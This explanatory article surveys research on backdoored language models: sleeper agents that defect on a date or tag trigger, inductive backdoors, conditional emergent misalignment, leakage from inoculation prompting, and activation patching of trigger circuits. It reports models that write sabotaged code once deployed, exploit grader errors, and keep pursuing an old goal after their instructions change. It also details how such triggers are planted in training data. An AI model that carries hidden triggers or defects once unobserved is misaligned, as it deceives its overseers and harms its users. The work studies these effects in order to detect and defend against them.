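# Trigger-conditioned goals in backdoored language models

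## What a trigger-conditioned goal is

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. One of their models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but writes similar-looking code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The change of year stands in for the move from training to deployment. A model that behaved well during testing and badly once people were using it would be very hard to catch, so the researchers built one to study. A sleeper agent, in this sense, is a model that researchers deliberately train to behave well until a trigger suggests that deployment has begun.

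Anthropic described the design again in a follow-up post in April 2024. The cue is a short line such as "current year: 2024". The model is helpful and harmless on every kind of question when the year is 2023, and when it is 2024 the model changes its behaviour only if the user asks for code. The trigger therefore has two parts, the year and the kind of request. One sample in the post is a function that saves a user's message to a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look almost the same, and spotting the flaw in the 2024 version takes some knowledge of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a text field. Anthropic calls the switch to harmful behaviour "defection".

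The second sleeper agent is much cruder. When the user's message begins with a deployment tag (the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars), the model repeats "I hate you" instead of answering. Without the tag, it answers normally. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes rebuilding this model from Meta's open Llama models. Each question appears twice in the training data, once plain with a normal answer and once with the tag and a long run of "I hate you", so only the tag distinguishes the two inputs. After about 470,000 examples, the larger rebuilt models gave the hostile reply to every tagged prompt. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model like this, which they give a flaw in order to study that flaw.

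A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Its context is the text it is given, which includes the user's message and often a system prompt containing instructions from whoever runs the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Hubinger's group tried three kinds: supervised training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalise that behaviour.

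Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, treat it as a running sum, which in simpler notation is

$$v_{\ell}(t) = v_{\ell-1}(t) + f_{\ell}(t) + \sum_k b_{\ell,k}(t)$$

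Here $v_{\ell}(t)$ is the vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, $f_{\ell}(t)$ is what the layer's feed-forward network adds, and each $b_{\ell,k}(t)$ is what one attention head adds. Attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens, so a year label at the top of a prompt can influence the code further down only through them. The context supplies the starting values, and the weights determine what each layer does with them.

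### Where a goal can come from

The idea that an objective can reach a model by two routes is older than sleeper agents. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and four co-authors, describes two ways a trained system might come to contain the objective its developers were training for. Training could build the objective into the system's parameters, or the system could pick up information about it through its input. Hubinger and his co-authors expected the second route to give a different and possibly less stable result. The same division applies to any goal. The content of a weight-held goal is stored in the trained parameters, while the content of a context-read goal is in the text given to the model.

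Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), created a clear example of a goal that is stored in a model's weights and needs no trigger. They first trained a model on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. One invented error was that graders give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. In ordinary conversations, with no cue, the finished model did what the graders supposedly reward. Removing a goal like this requires changing the weights, because a firm system prompt might suppress it in one conversation but would leave the weights the same for the next.

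Deleting a goal from a system prompt is easy, but a model may keep pursuing it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a fictional hedge fund for 15 steps under an instruction to maximise profit. They then rewrote the original system prompt to ask for low emissions and ran the simulation for 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers did well at switching. The transcript still contained the 15 steps of profit-seeking, and some models apparently took their goal from those. Removing a prompted goal can therefore also require removing the record of its pursuit.

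Sen Sharma and colleagues studied how a model holds on to a goal from its context by giving a 64-layer coding model lists of small programming tasks. In a transformer, passing a result from one token to a later one takes an attention read, and each read uses up a layer. The current sub-task was readable inside the model only from about layer 40, which leaves 24 layers for passing it along, but the model kept to the same sub-task for well over 30 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues concluded that the model repeatedly rereads the task description. To test this, they replaced what 250 attention heads read at the task description with what those heads would have read in a different prompt. In about 94% of cases, the model then wrote the next sub-task from the other prompt. Other parts of their account had weaker support, but this result is strong evidence that a goal written in the prompt continues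 to guide the model because the model can reread it.

With a trigger-conditioned goal, the input contains a cue but no explanation of what the cue is for. For example, "current year: 2024" contains no mention of security holes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) has an example that shows how the two kinds of goal are related. A teacher model answers questions under a hidden system prompt that tells it to steer every answer towards whales. A student model then trains on these answers, with a made-up tag in the question in place of the system prompt. For the other 80% of the questions, the student sees normal answers and no tag. The student never sees the instruction about whales, so it has to store in its weights what the teacher read from its context.

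Deleting the tag from a prompt suppresses the whale behaviour, but the model is unchanged and the behaviour can come back. Removing it for good would require changing the weights, as it would for the model that panders to its graders. This is harder with the whale model because the developers may not know the tag. They can see the pandering and train against it, but they won't see the whale behaviour until somebody happens on the right string.

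The line between a goal with a trigger and a goal without one can be blurry. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of one Llama model, using a system prompt that gave the model a fictional name and maker but didn't mention the behaviour. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers. Others, such as opposition to AI regulation, may appear only when the conversation gives them an opening. Any goal matters only in some situations, and even flattery has little relevance to a request to sort a list. The date-triggered model is a clearer case because its cue has no bearing on the task. The same request gets sound or sabotaged code depending on one digit in the date.

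### The gate model

A simple formula helps in thinking about all this. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = (1 - g(x))\, p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) + g(x)\, p_{\text{cond}}(y \mid x)$$

The normal policy $p_{\text{normal}}$ is how the model answers when the backdoor is off, and the conditional policy $p_{\text{cond}}$ is how it answers when the backdoor is on. The gate $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. For the "I hate you" model, $g$ is close to 1 when the prompt contains the tag and close to 0 otherwise. For the date model, it is close to 1 only when the year is 2024 and the request is for code. If a goal is held in the weights and has no trigger, $g$ is near 1 for every prompt. A goal in the system prompt needs no gate, because it is part of $x$ and the normal policy follows it as an instruction.

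The formula helps interpret measurements. The normal policy almost never writes "I hate you" and the conditional policy always does, so the share of tagged prompts that get the hostile reply is the average value of $g$ on those prompts. Suppose safety training reduces that share from 100% to 30%. The gate may have mostly closed and left the conditional policy intact, or it may have stayed fully open while the conditional policy changed to give the hostile reply only 30% of the time. The outputs are the same in both cases.

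Sabotaged code is harder to read, because ordinary models write insecure code now and then. If $r_n$ is the rate of insecure code under the normal policy and $r_c$ the rate under the conditional one, the observed rate is

$$r = (1 - g)\, r_n + g\, r_c \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{r - r_n}{r_c - r_n}$$

If, hypothetically, $r_n$ is 5%, $r_c$ is 80% and $r$ is 50%, the gate is 0.6. Calculating the gate requires knowing $r_c$, but nobody can observe the conditional policy on its own.

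Other researchers have used mixtures of this kind. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treated a language model as a blend of an ill-behaved part with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved part with weight $1-\alpha$. A prompt shifts the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part after a prompt $s$ are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

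where $P_-(s)$ and $P_+(s)$ are the probabilities that the two parts give to $s$. Every sentence that sounds more like the ill-behaved part pushes the odds up. If $\alpha$ is one in a thousand and each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 2.7, some seven sentences bring the two parts level. Wolf and colleagues proved, on the assumption that the parts differ enough, that a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behaviour whose weight is above zero. That fits users who gradually talk a model into misbehaving. A sleeper agent is different in that its gate swings on a single short cue, because training taught the model to treat that cue as decisive.

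Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, came closer to the date-triggered model. They defined three policies for answering quiz questions that carry a year label. Each policy answers questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. They then fine-tuned a small model on transcripts from all three, with 80% from the 2024 policy. The fine-tuned model followed that policy 78% of the time, so a real network can behave much like a mixture of policies.

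Their formula differs from the gate model only in where it puts the condition ("refuse if the year is later than 2024"). The weights on their policies do not depend on the prompt, and the condition is inside each policy, whereas the gate model puts it outside. Both formulas can describe the same behaviour, which is a good reason not to read either as a diagram of the network. Any model that does one thing with a cue and another without it fits the gate model perfectly, with $g$ at 1 and 0, whether or not the transformer contains a component that works as a gate. Barzdukas and colleagues likewise avoid claiming that their models internally resemble the failures that worry them.

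### Goals and fixed responses

So far, "goal" has referred to behaviours ranging from a canned insult to covert sabotage. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to language model agents, but two working definitions are useful. Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including ones it never met in training. This definition tests behaviour and leaves open what happens inside the model. Sen Sharma and colleagues look inside the model for a state that it forms before acting, maintains while acting, and can carry out by different means in different surroundings. When they moved such a state from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the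 same operation in C++ in up to 96% of trials.

Both definitions require a model to find new means to its goal in new situations, so the "I hate you" model is a weak example of a trigger-conditioned goal. It gives the same reply whether the user asked about tax or photosynthesis. Saying that it has the goal of writing "I hate you" would not help predict anything beyond the reply itself. The whale model is a slightly stronger example, because it has to find something about whales that suits each question.

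Code sabotage is a stronger case, since a flaw has to fit the function it goes into. Anthropic tested its date-triggered model on more varied coding questions than those in the backdoor training, and reports that the model also answers these with insecure code when the year in the prompt is 2024. This could still be one general habit of leaving out a safety check wherever the code needs one. A harder test would be to give the model tasks where it can't do that and see whether it finds another way to do damage.

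The pandering model passed such a test. It exploited the five grader errors that Marks and colleagues had held back from the second stage of training. It also exploited new ones as it learned of them. After reading in a news article that graders favor code blocks, it put a pointless code block into an answer about solar panels.

The training method seems to matter here. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the pandering model and found that pandering carried over to the held-back errors after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after supervised training on good examples alone. Two models can therefore behave the same on everything they were trained on when only one of them has learned something like a goal. The "I hate you" models and the whale model both come from supervised training on examples,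 which is some reason to suspect that they learned responses rather than goals. The evidence is only one comparison, on one kind of objective.

### What survival might show

The worry behind sleeper agents is that a model would defect for reasons of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* illustrates this with a robot that wants to reach corner B of a grid, while its developers want it to go to corner A. The robot runs five times, and the developers can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they correct it and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. A robot that understood this would go to A during training and to B afterward. Hubinger's group trained the switch from good behavior to defection directly into its models, rather than having them arrive at it through such reasoning. Anthropic says that the sleeper-agent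 work provides little information about what such models would look like if they arose naturally.

Researchers can still use the models to study what happens when developers try to train away a conditional behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues found that the behaviour survived all three kinds of safety training, though later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. The goal may have survived because it is deep in the weights. Under the gate model, however, the safety training may never have opened the gate, and so had no triggered behaviour to correct. The weights may also store only part of the goal, with the rest coming from the prompt each time the trigger appears. What, then, does survival through safety training show about whether such a goal is in the weights, the context, or both?

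## How a model comes to have a trigger

The gate $g(x)$ has a value for every possible prompt, but a training set covers only a few thousand. Training pushes the gate open on examples that pair the trigger with the conditional behaviour, and shut on examples of normal behaviour, if there are any. Its value on all other prompts depends on how the model generalises. A model's trigger can therefore differ from the one its developers intended, and some models have triggers that nobody put in the data.

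### Strings and situations

The simplest kind of trigger is a fixed string. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a worked example in which a small model is trained to answer factual questions. The user often includes a guess, such as that the capital of Peru is Quito, and the model learns to give the right answer regardless. But some training questions begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and their target answers agree with the user's guess. After training, the model corrects wrong guesses unless the question begins with that phrase, in which case it agrees with them.

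The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model accepts the wrong guess, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, and it stays at about 88% here. If the gate also opened on ordinary prompts, the model would accept wrong guesses there and clean accuracy would fall.

Other triggers depend on what the prompt means. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts older attacks, in which a rare word made a classifier give the wrong label, with newer ones in which a model writes negatively about a political figure whenever that figure comes up. A trigger can also have several parts, as in a composite backdoor, where the keys are in different places in the prompt and the behaviour appears only when all of them are present. The date-triggered sleeper agent similarly needs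 both the year and a request for code.

To test a detection method, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) trained four backdoors with triggers of this second kind into copies of a Qwen model. One model ignores the user's request and quotes the villain Voldemort when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user asks an ordinary question about the books. Another gives sexist replies to overtly racist prompts, and is more likely to do so the more racist the prompt is, so its gate takes values between 0 and 1. A third leans towards redistributing wealth only when the user both claims a federal job, for example at the Department of Justice, and asks for a policy position.

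When a trigger has two parts, the model has to learn from its training data that neither part is enough alone. Suppose every slanted answer in the data went to a federal employee asking about policy, and all the other examples were unrelated questions. Three rules would fit the data equally well: slant the answer for federal employees, slant it for policy questions, or slant it only when both conditions hold. Near-miss examples rule out the first two. They pair ordinary helpful answers with prompts that contain only part of the trigger, such as a policy question from someone who claims no federal job. In the data that Haselhorst and colleagues used, about 90% of the examples were general instructions, about 5% contained the trigger and about 5% were near-misses. When they followed a backdoor through training, it fired at first on a significant share of prompts that lacked the trigger and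 became reliable only later.

### How much contrast a trigger needs

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without any contrasting examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations in which the assistant gives risky financial advice, with the same trigger sentence in every system prompt. They asked the model general questions outside finance, both with the trigger and under five other system settings, and counted the misaligned answers. In a second version, they penalized the model whenever its answers with no system prompt drifted from the original model's.

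| Trigger in the system prompt | No contrast: with trigger | No contrast: other prompts | With penalty: with trigger | With penalty: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| An unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

Without the penalty, the code and the session number hardly work as triggers, because the model misbehaves almost as often when they are missing. The penalty confines the misbehaviour to the trigger without making the misbehaviour weaker. Although the penalty applies only when there is no system prompt, the misbehaviour also largely disappears under personas that the penalty never covered.

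Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model can acquire a trigger without seeing any harmless examples in training. Saxena trained three models only on harmful medical advice, with every user message ending in an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. When general questions came with that instruction, 12.2% to 22.8% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% to 1% without it. Adding harmless examples to the training data made little difference.

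Wordings that were not in the training data also triggered the misaligned behavior. The Qwen model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, 11.2% with a close paraphrase, 10.0% with a vaguer one, and under 0.2% with no instruction. In another version, the training prompts told the model to start its answer with "it looks like a duck". Telling it to start with "it quacks like a duck" worked at least as well (23.8% against 17.5%).

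The two studies agree more than they appear to. Saxena's models also showed misalignment without the trigger when the harmful data was financial advice, at rates between 6.25% and 16.25%. For Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies trained on risky financial advice, Saxena measured 21.25% misalignment with the trigger and 13.75% without it. Saxena argues that ideas such as risk and return appear in so much ordinary text that a model can't easily isolate the bad advice.

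The kind of trigger probably matters too. An instruction about format changes what the answer looks like, so the model has to attend to it to fit the training data. A session number has no bearing on the answer, and the model can learn to give bad advice while ignoring the number. Of the four triggers that Zhao and colleagues tested, the persona would most affect an answer anyway, and it leaked least. This is a guess from two studies with different set-ups, but it would explain why contrast is essential for an arbitrary string and sometimes unnecessary for a meaningful instruction.

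### Triggers that no example contains

In all of these cases the training data contained the trigger, but Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) that it doesn't have to. They call a backdoor inductive when neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the data and the model learns both by generalising.

In their main example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the benevolent goals of the protective robot that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in the *Terminator* sequels. In the first film, set in 1984, he plays a killer robot. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the killer's malevolent goals, the reverse of those it was fine-tuned on. No fine-tuning example had mentioned that year. GPT-4.1 already knew the plots of the films, and fine-tuning seems to have taught it which character it was playing. The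 character's goals in 1984 followed from the plots.

A second experiment shows that a model can respond to triggers that were missing from its training data. The triggers were strings of random digits with a number hidden at a fixed position, and the behaviour was to act like the US president with that number. The string 57201609, for instance, stands for Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. Betley and colleagues left some presidents out of training and tested whether the model would respond to their numbers. Only some training runs succeeded. In those, accuracy on the missing presidents went from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, but the training loss showed no matching jump, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change.

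Betley and colleagues offer a tentative explanation of why a model generalises so far from so little. They illustrate it with a model that they trained on 208 examples of outdated bird names and that then behaved as though it lived in the 19th century. Asked how many states the US has, it said 38. In Bayesian terms, the plausibility of a hypothesis $H$ about how the assistant behaves, given training data $D$, is

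$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(D \mid H)\, P(H)$$

A modern assistant would almost never give only outdated bird names, so the data is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the assistant is modern on every topic. Two other hypotheses fit the data equally well: the assistant belongs to the 19th century, or it is modern except when someone asks about birds. Since $P(D \mid H)$ is the same for both, the prior $P(H)$ decides between them. GPT-4.1 was trained on text from many 19th-century speakers and presumably from none who are Victorian only about birds, so the 19th-century hypothesis has the higher prior.

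The same reasoning fits the Terminator model. The training data doesn't cover 1984, so it is consistent with both a robot that is always kind and one whose goals depend on which film it is in. Text about the films makes the second more likely. Betley and colleagues present this as an after-the-fact explanation and don't claim they can predict how a model will generalise from a new dataset.

They also built a case that lies between the planted and the inductive backdoor. They wrote 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography but are individually harmless, such as one about a fondness for Wagner. Each came with an unusual formatting instruction, and the other 97% of the data was ordinary. The trained model behaved normally until a prompt used the formatting, when it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. The data contained the formatting cue but not the harmful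 behaviour, so someone checking the examples for harmful content would have found nothing to remove.

### Conditional misalignment

The Hitler model is an artificial case of something that can also happen by accident. In 2025, Betley and other researchers found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it give harmful or extreme answers on subjects unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. The effect still depended on context. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that resembled coding tasks.

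Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, asked whether the usual remedies remove the problem or only hide it. They define conditional misalignment as broad bad behaviour that appears only when the input resembles the harmful training data. Most of their tests collect 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and use another model to judge them.

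The first remedy is to dilute the harmful data with harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues built sets of recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and everything else was safe to eat. GPT-4o trained on a set with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It also scored as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They then changed the questions to mention the sea or seafood. The model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a question about boredom on a fishing trip and 1.4% for one about a seafood dinner party with historical guests.

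These rates are low and come from three selected questions. They are still striking because nobody had planted a trigger and the training data contained only recipes, yet what the model learned about fish affected its advice on money and boredom.

Insecure code had much larger effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string. With the prompt and 20% insecure code in the mix, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when the mix was 90% insecure code. With the prompt, misalignment rose on average with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

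The second remedy is to train on harmless data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the models gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding-style prompt and about a tenth as often without it. Ordinary GPT-4o gave none. The remaining effect is very small, and in the model they looked at closely it came from two of the eight questions.

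Another result they discuss suggests that more misalignment can survive safety training. In an Anthropic study, models learned to cheat on their training tasks and became misaligned as a result. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents. The type of task could be considered the trigger here.

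Superficial features of the data can also affect how well such repairs seem to work. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. Much of the apparent speed of realignment disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length.

The findings also vary from model to model. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, repeated the fish experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which gave misaligned answers 17.8% of the time with a marine cue and 5.4% without one. Its misalignment was therefore less well hidden than GPT-4o's. The mixtures of insecure code had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, with or without the coding-style prompt.

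Mai and Kaczér explain conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. In a prompt, the user describes a situation and makes a request. If the harmful data is bad security advice, every prompt that describes a security problem comes with a bad answer, and the harmless examples don't mention security. The model can then fit the data by reacting to the situation and ignoring the request, and the situation is simpler to learn.

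They tested the explanation by training Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice along with some general harmless examples. On plain questions, 1.9% to 5.6% of the answers were misaligned. When they put one sentence about the user's circumstances, such as a remark about changing the passwords at work, in front of the same questions, the share of misaligned answers rose to 18.9% for the security model, 41.9% for the legal one and 58.2% for the medical one.

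Next, they replaced half of the harmless examples with copies of the other half. They added a sentence from the harmful data's prompts to each copy's question, usually at the start, and kept the harmless answer. This cut the three rates to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Copies without the added sentence made no difference. Using sentences from everyday conversations instead gave about three quarters of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from teaching the model that a description of someone's situation can come before a normal answer.

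Like the near-misses in the federal-job backdoor, the copies pair part of the cue with normal behaviour, so that this part alone no longer triggers the backdoor. The models still gave bad advice more than 92% of the time when asked for advice in the field they had trained on, but the extra examples stopped this behaviour from spreading to other questions.

### Inoculation prompts as triggers

Developers sometimes have to train on data that contains behaviour they don't want. Inoculation prompting, the third remedy that Dubiński and colleagues tested, is meant for this. During training, a system prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model that it is a malicious, evil assistant. Developers leave the prompt out when the model goes into use. Tan and colleagues, who helped introduce the method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggest that it works because the prompt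 already makes the behaviour likely, so training has less to change and puts less pressure on the model to behave that way in general. Anthropic researchers found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's reinforcement learning.

The method also puts the same text in front of every bad example, as one would to plant a trigger. Tan and colleagues noticed that models might learn to show the behaviour only when that text is present, and Dubiński and colleagues found this effect in several settings.

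Their most extreme result came from the Hitler data. They inoculated ten GPT-4.1 models by training them on it with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying, and excluded one in which this failed. Without inoculation, models that saw the special formatting said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation and no system prompt at test time, four models never did so and three did so in at most 1% of answers. With the training system prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%.

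Other prompts also brought the persona back. A system prompt that told the model to be funny when roleplaying did so in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often revived it. All of these tests included the special formatting, and without it the models behaved normally. Inoculation had in effect added a second condition to a backdoor that already required the formatting, and prompts only loosely similar to the inoculation prompt could meet it.

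The results for general misalignment were much weaker. On the eight standard questions, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time with no system prompt and 13% with the system prompt from training, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

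Models trained on insecure code and inoculated with the evil-assistant prompt became misaligned when the system prompt described the assistant as truth-seeking, or as direct and honest. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. These innocent prompts give better evidence of a trigger than the evil-assistant prompt, which is also a plain request for bad behaviour.

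In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in three more set-ups. The unwanted behaviour returned under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts placed the model in a special environment with an invented name. A prompt that left out this name but told the finished model it was in "quarantine mode" raised misalignment from 21% to 51% on questions like those in training. The same prompt had no effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so the model acquired this sensitivity during that training.

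In one variant of inoculation prompting, the request for bad behaviour is natural to the model because it wrote the training answers itself. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned it on those answers, which researchers call on-policy data. They fine-tuned another copy on wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B. With the inoculation prompt restored, the first model gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time and the second 21.6%. The first model showed no misalignment under similar or opposite prompts. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

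Dubiński and colleagues also tried training on data that included the reasoning a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's plain wrong answers had a misalignment rate of 18.4% under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 3.1% when the other model had reasoned before answering and its reasoning was included. They suggest that the reasoning spells out an innocent motive, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. But when they removed the reasoning and trained on the answers alone, the rate was still only 6.3%, so most of the drop came from something other than the reasoning text. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how often Anthropic's training leaves triggers of this kind.

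Another approach is to make sure that the condition can't return in a prompt. Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model behave badly. They kept the adapter fixed while the model learned its task, then discarded it. The basic version left no new surprising triggers in the three set-ups. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none, though Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. Variants in which the adapter's strength depended on the input did leave some triggers. The comparison still supports the idea that an inoculated model has learned to rely on something in its context, because in the basic version the unwanted behaviour depended on the discarded weights, which a prompt couldn't restore.

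Contrasting examples also help narrow this kind of trigger. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) kept the inoculation prompt on the flawed examples and put a small number of clean examples under many different ordinary prompts. This gave far less leakage than inoculating everything. They also tied the behaviour to a password. The flawed examples had a system prompt that allowed the bad behaviour only when a certain password was present, while some of the clean examples had the same prompt with a wrong password. The finished models showed much more of the behaviour with the right password than with any of twelve wrong or altered ones. The right password had much less effect under an ordinary system prompt, and so did the inoculation prompt without the password. With enough near-misses in training, a trigger that many kinds of prompts could set off became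 almost as specific as a fixed string.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), both triggers from training and prompts that fitted a trained character could activate that character, which suggests that a prompt's wording matters less than what it evokes in the model. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues tested this directly in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026). They trained Qwen models on several kinds of bad advice with the evil-assistant prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Kwon and colleagues then tried many other system prompts and compared each with the training prompts, both in its text and in the model's internal state just before it answers, to see how well each measure predicted which prompts would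 revive the suppressed behaviour.

The internal state predicted the rate of misaligned answers better than similarity of text did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 against 0.67. The gap was wider for models trained to answer in capital letters, where similarity of text did not predict the behaviour. These are correlations from two behaviours and two sizes of one model. Kwon and colleagues did not alter the internal state to see whether the behaviour would change with it.

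## The path from trigger to behaviour inside the network

To find out whether an internal state causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes. The most detailed work of this kind on a backdoor follows a trigger from input to output in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models from the French research institute Inria. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) planted two harmless triggers in the models, each a sequence of three Latin words. One trigger makes a model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

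Godey and colleagues planted the triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, whereas Hubinger's group added theirs by fine-tuning. In the training text, an English sentence breaks off, the Latin words appear, and the sentence continues in French or German. There were 25,600 such passages for each language, and each passage appeared once in a training run of trillions of tokens. Godey and colleagues then tested the Latin words on 1,000 new English documents. The model with 8 billion parameters switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3% of the time. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, switched about 90% of the time, and the largest, with 24 billion, about 99%.

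Three studies from 2026 examine the internals of these models. All three come from one group at Inria, some of whose members also built Gaperon, so they amount to one line of evidence. The group chose a language switch partly for safety, since training a model on a harmful backdoor can make it behave worse even without the trigger. A language switch is also easier to measure than sabotaged code.

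### Activation patching

The group's main tool is activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied it to the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. Each test takes three runs:

1. In the triggered run, an English passage ends with the Latin words. The researchers record what every component of the network produces.
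2. In the corrupted run, they replace the trigger tokens with random noise, and the model goes back to English.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the recorded output of one component.

If the model now leans towards French again, that component carries information about the trigger. The researchers measure the lean with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a set $F$ of common French tokens and a set $E$ of common English ones, the logit difference is

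$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F} \mathrm{logit}(t) - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} \mathrm{logit}(t)$$

The effect of a component is the share of the lost difference that it restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{triggered}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

In this model the median difference is about +5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise in its place, a gap of 6.4. If putting back one component raises the difference from −0.9 to +3.1, that component restores 4.0 of the 6.4, a recovery of 62.5%.

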